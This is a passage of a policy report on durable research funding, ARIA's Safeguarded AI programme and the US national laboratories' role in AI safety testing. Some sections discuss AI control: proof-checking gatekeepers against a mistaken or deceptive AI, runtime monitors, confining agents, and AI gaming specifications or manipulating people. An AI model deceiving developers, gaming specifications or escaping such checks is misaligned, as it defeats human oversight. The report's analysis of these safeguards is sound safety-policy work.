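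Budget fights can also change what the agency works on. *President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*, a summary by the mechanical engineers' society ASME, reports that the administration wanted to refocus ARPA-E on the administration's priorities, including AI and fusion fuels. In describing the agency's mission, the department emphasizes "reliable, firm power" and does not mention emissions, although Congress made reducing them one of the agency's legal goals. Program directors will find it harder to look for neglected research areas if the acceptable subjects change with each administration.

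Lane and colleagues report that in 2025 the department canceled hundreds of grants it had already awarded, on the grounds that they no longer fit its priorities. They call the cancellations illegal and argue that such uncertainty discourages companies and universities from working with the government at all. Their figures cover the whole department, not ARPA-E specifically. But an active manager needs the power to end projects that perform poorly, and applicants will trust that power less if the government also ends projects for political reasons.

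### Ways to make a promise last

Writing research funding into law can make it more durable, but some laws protect it more than others. The Energy Act of 2020 authorized $761 million for ARPA-E in fiscal 2025, but Congress appropriated $460 million. An authorization is therefore little firmer than Mission Innovation's pledge.

An appropriation is much stronger, but Congress usually has to renew it every year. Congress can also appropriate money several years ahead, as it did for energy projects in the 2021 infrastructure law. That did not fully protect the money, because a later Congress can take back anything the government has not yet committed to a recipient. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration asked to cancel $15.2 billion of it in the 2027 budget. According to Lane and colleagues, Congress had redirected almost $4 billion the year before, and the House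 bill for 2027 would redirect another $2.8 billion.

Presidents have also found ways around appropriations. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires while Congress is still considering the request. Roll Call's *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) reports that senators left limits on this tactic out of the summer's stopgap deal. ARPA-E has some protection because its project money never expires, but its staff money lasts only two years and is more exposed. An agency designed to withstand this kind of pressure should probably have non-expiring money for both projects and staff.

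An endowment goes further by handing over a large sum at the start. The recipient invests it and spends only part of the returns, so it never has to ask for more. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute pays for its scientists this way. The difficulty is the price. If an endowment can safely pay out 4 percent a year, then providing $350 million a year takes

$350 million / 0.04 = $8.75 billion

or 25 years of ARPA-E's current budget at once. A government could make the sum smaller by letting the agency spend all of it over, say, ten years, which would take at most $3.5 billion. In either case the money would have to sit in a body outside the government, or a later legislature could take it back. Politicians would also lose their main way of correcting an agency that was failing. A philanthropist who trusts the people in charge may accept that, but legislators have good reasons not to.

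Britain took an intermediate approach with ARIA, initially promising the agency £800 million over several years so that its first Programme Directors could plan without waiting for an annual budget fight. The law that created ARIA also lets ministers dissolve it only after ten years. Parliament could still repeal that law, and because the law doesn't protect ARIA's budget, a future government could leave the agency open with very little to spend.

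Multi-year settlements are easier to keep in Britain, where the government normally has a majority in Parliament and can pass its own budget. But this also leaves ARIA with less protection if the government turns against it. ARPA-E survived the first Trump administration because Congress could overrule the president's budget, but Parliament usually wouldn't protect a British agency from a hostile government in the same way.

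## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK's ARPA-type agency, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to give AI systems the kind of safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Less than two years in, ARIA cancelled its largest planned award, and in 2026 it turned the programme toward cybersecurity. When AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected, the agency changed its plans quickly, as the ARPA model is supposed to allow. But it also dropped some of the work most directly relevant to controlling advanced AI.

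### The original plan

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, designed the programme and became its first Programme Director. The Next Web (2024) reported the programme's launch that April.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, argued that testing cannot establish that an AI system is safe. Developers usually try a model on a long list of prompts, or ask skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving. These tests can reveal problems, but a model that passes them might still fail on a prompt that nobody tried. Developers also need many more tests when failures have to be rare. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure, and the result holds only for conditions like those in the tests.

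Dalrymple wanted a proof instead, and a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only if the proof was valid. For an AI that runs an electricity grid, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand, weather and equipment failures might vary. People review every change to the model.
2. The people affected decide how much risk they will accept, and the team turns their decision into a formal specification, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout.
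3. An AI system learns to run the grid, and another AI searches for a proof that it will meet the specification in the modeled world.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof. The grid's operators install the AI system only if the proof passes.

A gatekeeper can also check each action while the system runs. The AI has to prove that a backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state after the action. If the proof fails or arrives too late, the backup controller takes over.

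People don't have to trust the AI that writes the proofs, because checking a proof is mechanical even though finding one can be very hard. A mistaken or deceptive AI would only produce a proof that fails the check. People still have to trust the model, the specification and the checker.

Specifications can be subtle. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If a storm would have injured the same person anyway, the injury doesn't count against the AI.

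Dalrymple's larger hope was to change how companies and governments develop advanced AI. In his simplified game-theoretic model, each developer decides whether to use superhuman AI freely or only inside systems with guarantees. Developers in the model could agree to the safer course if it would protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, earn more than 5 percent of what unconstrained AI would. The programme was meant to help persuade real developers that both were possible.

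### What a quantitative safety guarantee promises

A quantitative safety guarantee is evidence that a system will meet a written safety specification, either always or with at most a stated probability of failure, provided that a stated model of the world is right. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also accepts an estimate of that maximum probability that gets closer to the true value with more computing time. It ranks verification methods from 0, for no guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary tests rank near the bottom. Only the top three levels, where the developer at least knows how much of the system's possible behavior remains unchecked, count as strong guarantees.

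One kind of proof works by giving every possible state of the system a number, V, that satisfies three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the average value of V at the next step is no higher than its value now.

The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V's starting value. If V starts at 0.01, the chance is at most 1 percent, however long the system runs.

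To see why, imagine running the system many times and freezing each run the moment it becomes unsafe. V never rises on average, so its average over all the runs stays at or below 0.01. V is at least 1 in every unsafe run and at least 0 in the others, so at most 1 percent of the runs can be unsafe without pushing the average above 0.01.

Take a very simple grid whose state is the number of steps, k, that separate it from a blackout. At each moment, the controller lets the grid slip one step closer with probability 1/11 and otherwise moves it one step away. Let V = 0.1^k, which equals 1 at a blackout and 0.01 two steps away. Starting from two steps away, the average value of V at the next moment is

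(1/11) × 0.1 + (10/11) × 0.001 = 0.01

V does not rise on average at this distance or any other, so a grid that starts two steps from a blackout has at most a 1 percent chance of ever having one.

Mathematicians call a quantity like V a supermartingale. A real grid has too many possible states for anyone to write a suitable V by hand, but an AI can search for one, and checking the three conditions is usually much easier than finding V.

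The guarantee depends on the figure of 1/11 being accurate. If the real grid slips toward a blackout one time in six, the chance of a blackout is 4 percent. The proof would still be valid, but the grid it describes would differ from the real one.

### The money and the technical areas

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a different doubt. The first would build languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs, because skeptics said nobody could formally define safety in the real world. In the second, machine learning researchers would show that AI with a guarantee could compete with AI without one. The third, applications, would show that organizations would use AI with a guarantee. The table uses plain names for the areas because ARIA has since renumbered them.

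| Part | Awards | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects | funded |
| Software and user interfaces | £14.2 million planned for 3–6 teams | funded, with a larger budget |
| Machine learning | £18 million planned for one nonprofit | cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | nine teams | continuing to their scheduled ends |
| Applications, second phase | further physical systems | dropped |
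| Cybersecurity | £22 million for eight projects | added in 2026 |

Most of the theory projects listed on an earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page went to universities, though some went to independent researchers. Many use category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that describes how things fit together. The researchers' joint task is to write one dissertation-length document defining languages that can describe anything from a neural network to a chemical plant. Dalrymple expected them to switch problems as often as every month if the work required it.

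The software teams turn this theory into usable tools. They had 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue, according to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the competition.

By contrast, ARIA planned to give the machine learning award to a single institution, which would work in secret under a board responsible for ensuring that the benefits outweighed the risks. A method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also help someone with a harmful one, so Dalrymple did not want it to spread before anyone had thought through the consequences. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

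The first applications teams started in 2025, and University of Oxford researchers led two of them (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). Dalrymple wanted the teams to work on problems that scientists already understood but that were too complex for existing methods, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain.

According to ARIA's published figures, the software budget, the cybersecurity projects and the £18 million that ARIA later moved to tooling add up to £54.2 million. That would leave less than £5 million for 22 theory projects, nine applications teams and everything else, so some of these budgets have probably changed.

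### Cancelling the largest award

In November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million award closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with him, the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately. Dalrymple had not realized that he could do that, but he quickly agreed, as did the chief executive when they called him.

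Dalrymple's reason was that many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for now seemed likely to arrive without its help. The winner would have trained AI to build models and write proofs. Over the previous year, every new AI system from the frontier developers had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI on long software tasks, were consistent with this.

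Later evidence supports his view on writing proofs. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes a project that used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proving theorems, to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The project also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

But the award was also meant to find ways of training an AI controller so that someone could prove it safe. General progress in proof writing doesn't obviously produce such methods. Frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at mathematics and programming, and weaker ones to make them easier to verify. ARIA may have been right to cancel the award as designed, but there was a stronger case that a smaller award for this purpose would fund work that wouldn't otherwise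 happen.

By the time of the cancellation, ARIA had already paid teams to prepare proposals, and other applicants had presumably done a lot of unpaid work. Still, stopping before the award began was much cheaper than stopping halfway through, and ARPA-E's staff seldom ended projects outright once they were running.

ARIA next dropped the second phase of physical applications, and explained why on the current version of its *Safeguarded AI* page. The agency had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a chat service that will attempt almost anything. The demonstration was worth doing if developers might hold back AI with dangerous uses until they had a safer way to offer it. Developers released such AI anyway, so a demonstration on a supply chain was unlikely to change their decisions.

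Dalrymple then became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann replaced him as Programme Director. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began and had effectively run it with him, so this handover probably lost less knowledge than most.

The new thesis, which Ammann published in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, drops two assumptions behind the original plan. ARIA no longer thinks it has to build specialized AI, and has moved the £18 million into tools that any capable AI can use. It also no longer expects an international consensus on gatekeepers to come in time. The programme now aims to make society harder to damage, starting with the software that other systems depend on.

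A good argument for this change is that a gatekeeper restrains only AI whose owner chooses to use one, whereas a secure water system is protected from a hacker's AI no matter who built that AI. If developers won't agree on safeguards soon, defenses that don't need their agreement become more valuable.

### The precedent from DARPA

ARIA's main evidence that verified software can withstand a serious attack comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes it. Kathleen Fisher, who led the program, is now ARIA's chief executive.

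DARPA began by giving professional hackers six weeks with each of its test vehicles, along with the documents and source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. In one demonstration, they connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it stop responding to its operator and took control.

The researchers then had three phases of 18 months each to make the vehicles secure, with another attack at the end of each phase. In the first phase they rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines. They proved that attackers could not exploit memory errors in the software, and that it would ignore any message without the right credentials. The hackers had another six weeks and failed to get in.

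The second phase included a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Replacing all the software on such a machine is rarely practical, so the researchers put unverified programs in a compartment sealed off by seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system). This time the hackers started with full control of the compartment. They could wreck the camera software inside it but could not reach anything else, even when they attacked the quadcopter during a flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

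Hackers at DEF CON, a large security conference, later failed to hack the quadcopter too, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. DARPA reports that parts of the US government and industry have adopted the program's tools.

These results are impressive, and the attacks make them more convincing than a developer's own tests. But DARPA ruled out physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Proofs can rest on false assumptions, as Fisher and colleagues illustrate with CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a machine). A researcher stress-testing compilers found no bugs in CompCert's verified core, but did find some in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware.

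The biggest obstacle was the labor that verification required. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Fisher and colleagues put the effort at 22 person-years, including nine spent on tools and methods, while ARIA uses 27. At ARIA's figure, verifying a million lines of code would take nearly 3,000 person-years. Most of the other systems Fisher and colleagues list needed less work for their size, but verification was still too slow and specialized for most software companies.

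### Eight cybersecurity projects

AI could make proofs much less work to produce, and ARIA is testing whether it does. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 programming tasks that each required a program and a proof that it met its specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in Lean. Models have improved since then, but the programs were much smaller than an operating system.

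ARIA offered £20 million in May 2026, planning to fund three to six teams at £2.5–3.5 million each and one independent team of attackers. By late 2026 it was backing eight projects with £22 million. The projects' targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA reviews further proposals every quarter, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

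The projects work in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a specification. The attackers, who can watch the work throughout, then have a week to break the component. In the last week, the team studies what the attackers found and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

A project that started on the planned date of September 1, 2026 would have time for about eight cycles before the work ends in November 2027. ARIA expects a typical team to have two to four people and to use up to £200,000 of computing per cycle on average. Over eight cycles, computing would cost up to £1.6 million, around half of a typical award. ARIA is betting that a few experts using a lot of AI can do what used to take a large group many years.

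Short cycles make sense when AI improves this quickly, because a target that was too hard in September may be easy by March. They also give ARPA-style managers concrete results to act on, since a successful attack is harder to explain away than a missed milestone. But a team may prefer components it can finish in six weeks over larger ones that matter more. ARIA tries to prevent this by approving every target and letting teams build on their earlier work.

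### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Critics of Dalrymple's approach have mostly attacked the world model. Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the world precisely enough to apply them. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objected that even with a proof, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that time working out directly what could go wrong.

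Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) replies that a model can be useful without being exact. Suppose a model predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the temperature is 43, the model was vague but correct, and a proof that a machine is safe at any temperature below 50 still applies. A guarantee also doesn't have to rule out every failure. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the programme at ARIA, pointed out in response to Dickson that a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

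This answer works well for machines whose limits engineers already know, such as the capacity of a power line, but less well for people. A model that allows people to do anything is certainly correct, but hardly any AI system would be provably safe in it. A narrower model might leave out the behavior that a manipulative AI would try to cause. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could set reliable limits on human psychology, which is a fair question because the method is meant for AI that may be able to exploit human psychology.

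Small errors in a model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Over n steps, a proof that the system is safe in the model gives a probability of safety in the real world of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong each minute, the guarantee falls to about 87 percent after one day. The plan therefore includes monitors that compare the model with the real world and hand over to a backup controller when the two diverge. It makes sense to keep checking the model because the guarantee depends on it, though Hatfield-Dodds thought monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

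Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. That helps anyone who audits the system. But people may repeat the 1 percent figure and forget the assumptions behind it.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that the AI itself would be too large to verify, since even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that a gatekeeper needs to check only what the AI proposes to do, not how it reached the proposal.

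They also disagreed about machines that make DNA, which Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had suggested putting under formal control. Hatfield-Dodds thought this would mean proving that a DNA sequence was harmless to people, which is far beyond present biology. Omohundro said the machine would only have to prove that the sequence was on a list approved by experts. His version is feasible, but only because the experts have already made the difficult judgment about which sequences are safe. Many gatekeepers will probably have the same limitation, in that they can enforce a rule very reliably but depend on somebody else to write a good one.

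### Whether the specification is right

The zlib proof shows how a specification can leave something out. It guarantees that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program that left every file unchanged would pass the same test and be useless. Similar gaps are much harder to notice in the specification for a hospital or a power grid than in the one for zlib.

An AI that searches hard for a way to satisfy a specification may find one that the people who wrote it did not intend. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once an AI optimizes against it. Their suggestions include using several specifications together and having AI look for cases where two of them disagree.

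ARIA accepts the objection. In its call for proposals, it warns that a specification may be incomplete and that a team may overlook some real ways of attacking the system, which is why it uses independent attackers. They are a sensible precaution, but they bring back the weakness of testing that Dalrymple set out to avoid, because a week without a successful attack does not show that none is possible. The proof still helps a great deal by ruling out whole classes of error, so the attackers can concentrate on the specification and the assumptions.

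### Whether this is still AI safety research

Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the prospect of better software security but wrote that "it's not really an AI safety agenda", though it could be part of one. The comment predates ARIA's change of direction and applies more strongly now, because a proof that a network firewall works does not show whether an advanced AI will pursue the goals its developers intended.

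There are several replies. Developers need secure computers to stop thieves from copying their most capable models. AI control depends on barriers that even an untrustworthy model can't get through. The sealed compartment on DARPA's helicopter is a good precedent. It protected the aircraft from software that attackers fully controlled, and developers could confine an AI agent in much the same way. Dalrymple also expects the tools to help people oversee AI that does research, because a program that must be proved correct in every case is harder to fake than one that must only pass some tests.

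These replies justify some of the new work better than the rest. Developing software that confines AI agents is clearly AI safety research. Verifying code for Android phones is mainly computer security, though it would limit the harm hackers could do with AI.

Even complete success would leave many attacks possible. ARIA's call covers only "pure cyber" attacks, which send data to a computer to exploit flaws in its code. It excludes attacks that exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or trick employees, so an AI could still get in by persuading an employee to hand over a password. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks.

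### Results so far and the 2027 deadline

Most of the programme's public results are preparatory. An applications team led by the startup HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now working with industrial partners on possible products. Galois, a software research company that also worked on HACMS, is developing a benchmark called Metron to find out where AI goes wrong when it reasons formally about code. The cybersecurity projects are too new to judge.

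Hatfield-Dodds's harshest criticism, that guaranteed safe AI was "vaporware", still lacks a decisive answer. A defender replied in early 2025 that researchers had only just begun and had never promised a working system so soon. That was fair then, but it will be a weak defence when the programme ends in December 2027.

ARIA originally planned to show that AI with a guarantee could beat existing methods on both performance and robustness in at least one field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The goal in Ammann's thesis is to produce "credible proof points" on important systems, along with the open-source tools that made them possible. That goal is more realistic for the time left, but vaguer. Anyone could check whether solar power had reached SunShot's target of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, but ARIA could describe almost any verified component as a credible proof point.

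ARIA could easily be more specific. It could publish how much human work each verified component took and compare it with seL4, where one person-year covered about 350 lines of code. It could release the attackers' reports, including unfavorable ones, once teams had fixed the flaws. It could also count the verified components that organizations are using, since the applications area was created to address doubts about adoption.

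Adoption may be the hardest part, because it will mostly happen after the funding ends. Ammann has not yet decided who will maintain the tools after 2027, or how verified components will reach the companies that run critical infrastructure. She is also considering another competition for applications in 2027, but its winners would have less than a year to finish unless ARIA extends the programme.

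## National laboratories as a home for AI safety and evaluation research

ARIA still has to find someone to maintain Safeguarded AI's tools after 2027. The US Department of Energy's national laboratories are permanent, and they have secure buildings, nuclear weapons experts and some of the world's fastest computers. They have already tested commercial AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, and are probably the best place in the country for such tests. The case is weaker for giving them other kinds of AI safety research, or for letting the department decide which models are safe to release.

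### What the laboratories are

The government owns the 17 laboratories, but contractors run all except one. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley, for example, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. The Department of Energy sets each laboratory's mission, provides most of its money and grades the contractor every year. Most staff work for the contractor, so civil service pay scales don't apply to them.

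The laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The bill, now defunct, would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop AI and evaluate its risks (summarized in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, 2024).

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a part of the Department of Energy with its own administrator. After the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, their scientists had to use computer simulations and tests of individual parts to judge whether aging warheads would still work. Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's conclusions. This work is good practice for judging a dangerous system that nobody can safely try out, although scientists understand the physics of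 a bomb much better than the behavior of a large AI model.

The department also sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar scale for AI, which the laboratories would help write within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. But a nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. AI has no equivalent measure. The computing power used to train a model is easy to count but only a rough guide to what the model can do.

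### Testing models for nuclear knowledge

US law treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret no matter who works it out. An AI company therefore can't just hire someone to check whether its model gives correct answers about building a bomb. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of the company's Claude models in a secure environment.

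The NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with people without security clearances, and Anthropic turned the list into the classifier. They could not share real data with each other, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy. Instead, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from the NNSA's examples, and the NNSA checked the classifier's labels.

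In this test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones and labeled 96.2 percent correctly overall. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The percentages also show roughly how many were harmful. If h is the harmful share, the classifier's only errors were the 5.2 percent of h that it missed, so

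1 − 0.052h = 0.962

and h is about 0.73. Out of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier with a true false alarm rate of nearly 4 percent could still get through 80 harmless prompts without a mistake, so the perfect score says less than it seems to.

False alarms matter a lot here because very few people ask a chatbot about building nuclear weapons. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise almost 10,000 false alarms.

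The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing them. A second system, which summarizes flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers used deliberately alarming prompts, and a real weapons builder would probably be more careful.

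Anthropic planned to share the approach with other frontier developers. The classifier can't protect models whose weights anyone can download, since users can run them without it.

### Working with the Commerce Department

The laboratories' main government partner is a center in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It opened as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

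The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) divides the testing of AI models between Energy and the Department of Commerce. Energy leads classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats, and also runs tests for chemical and biological ones. Commerce leads unclassified tests for a wider range of threats, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and negotiates on behalf of both departments for access to companies' models. Energy also agreed to make its best effort to give Commerce time on its supercomputers and classified test systems. The memorandum lasts five years, but it is not legally binding and commits no money, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice.

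Ten of the laboratories also belong to a government task force, set up in November 2024, on testing AI for national security risks, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The May 2026 agreements in the title allow testing in classified environments.

More recent work has tended to go elsewhere. In October 2026 the Commerce center's partnership with a private company, Scale AI, produced a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions about chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly; the best answered about two thirds. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.

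For cyberattacks, President Trump turned to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are capable enough to need special handling. The order requires consultation with the Department of Commerce and lets other agencies take part "as appropriate", but it doesn't name the Department of Energy.

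### The Genesis Mission and the AI budget

The Department of Energy's largest AI effort, the Genesis Mission, is about using AI for science. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, and *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, counts 15 federal agencies in it. According to NIST, the goal is to make American research twice as productive and influential within ten years. The department is to connect its laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for researchers and AI systems. *Launching the Genesis Mission*, the White House order, requires the platform to meet standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. These standards protect the platform from spies and hackers, which is different from making sure its AI behaves as intended.

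NIST joined the mission in August 2026 with two projects. One uses AI to increase drone production tenfold in two years, and the other develops AI agents to defend critical infrastructure from hackers. NIST's announcement does not mention testing frontier models.

For fiscal 2027, the Department of Energy requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would lead the mission and coordinate all the department's AI research. According to the department's *Budget in Brief* (2026), the money would come from unspent infrastructure funds and support AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. The same request would cut the Office of Science's budget by $1.1 billion.

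The table shows the department's AI spending in millions of dollars, using the Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of AI and Quantum | none | none | 1,200 |
| Office of Science | 274 | 373 | 370 |
| NNSA | 176 | 283 | 225 |
| Everything else | 319 | 234 | 174 |
| Total | 769 | 889 | 1,969 |

Without the new office, AI spending would fall by 13 percent from 2026. (ARPA-E spent $117.5 million on AI in 2025 but has not set a figure for the later years, which explains much of the drop in the last category.)

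The budget has no line for AI safety. The closest matches are $52.4 million for nuclear nonproliferation, partly for studying how AI could help an adversary build nuclear weapons, and $17.8 million for the cybersecurity office, partly for countering hostile uses of AI. Together they make up 3.6 percent of the total, but the share for this work is smaller because both lines also pay for using AI as a tool, such as to detect foreign weapons programs. The Office of Science plans some research on verifying and validating AI, but the department doesn't give an amount.

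The Department of Energy's other spending follows the same pattern. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department announced $159 million in new Genesis Mission awards in October 2026. Congress will probably have to set aside money for AI safety research if it wants the laboratories to do much of it.

### Energy or Commerce

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Department of Energy to evaluate AI models. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would give the department 90 days to set up a testing program for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and those that refused could not release the model. Violators would pay at least $1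 million a day.

The program would run classified tests, using testers as skilled as real attackers, to estimate how likely a model is to escape control, deceive its developers or help a foreign adversary. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

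Under the bill, a developer that cooperates can release its model no matter how badly the model does in the tests, because the main purpose is to collect evidence for Congress. The bill authorizes no money and doesn't mention the national laboratories, though the department would almost certainly use them.

In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, saying that AI agents had recently hacked into public websites. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled the House would not act before its six-week recess.

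By December the leading proposals gave the role to the Commerce Department. The table compares them with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Department | Who tests the models | When the government can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy | the department, with outside assessors where feasible | if the developer doesn't take part |
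| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce | government evaluators inside the companies | if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | independent organizations | unless it has approved the model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Commerce | independent organizations | if the model is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding safety standards |

The Commerce Department is an understandable choice because it already has a testing center and agreements with developers, but the Energy Department has more of the scientists and equipment that classified tests require. Congress could use both by letting Commerce regulate while the national laboratories do some of the testing.

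### Access, people and speed

The argument for the laboratories rests on several claims:

- They can get access to frontier models.
- They can hire people who know how to test them.
- They can work fast enough for the results to be useful.
- They can keep dangerous knowledge secret without making their results impossible to check.
- They can judge AI fairly while their department promotes it.

OpenAI has deployed its models at several of the laboratories to help with research, and has signed an agreement with the department to look for more such work. But safety testers need more access than ordinary users do. They may want to see a model before its release, try it without its safeguards or examine its weights. Under the 2024 memorandum, the laboratories depend on Commerce to negotiate this access, which companies can refuse. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make access compulsory, but Congress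 could instead give Commerce the power to require it. Developers might prefer to send their weights to a site that already guards nuclear secrets, which is a modest advantage for the laboratories.

The laboratories can staff some kinds of AI safety research more easily than others. Testing a model's nuclear knowledge takes weapons scientists, and the laboratories employ more of them than anyone else in the country. Interpretability and alignment take machine learning researchers, whom frontier developers can pay several times as much. The contractors that run the laboratories have more freedom over salaries than a federal agency does, but not enough to close that gap. Staff who do classified work also need a clearance, which can take many months and is normally limited to US citizens, so a large part of the field is excluded. The number of researchers at the laboratories, 40,000, is therefore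 a poor guide to how much AI safety research they could do.

The national laboratories have not been fast so far. Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier in August 2025, 16 months after the partnership began, and had released Claude 3.5, 3.7 and 4 in the meantime. The Commerce Department was no faster, taking 20 months from announcing its partnership with Scale to publishing DualChem. But the first test of each kind takes the longest. Once evaluators have a good set of questions, they can put them to each new model in days, and the NNSA's 2027 budget request includes money to make this process repeatable. The Energy Department's contracting may be a more lasting problem. The department took a year to agree on terms with eight fusion companies that wanted its money, and AI companies would have less reason to be patient.

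### Secrecy and open science

Some tests have to be secret because a public list of correct answers about bomb design would be more dangerous than most chatbots. Even harmless questions lose their value once they are public, because developers may train their models on them. Scale kept DualChem's questions private for this reason.

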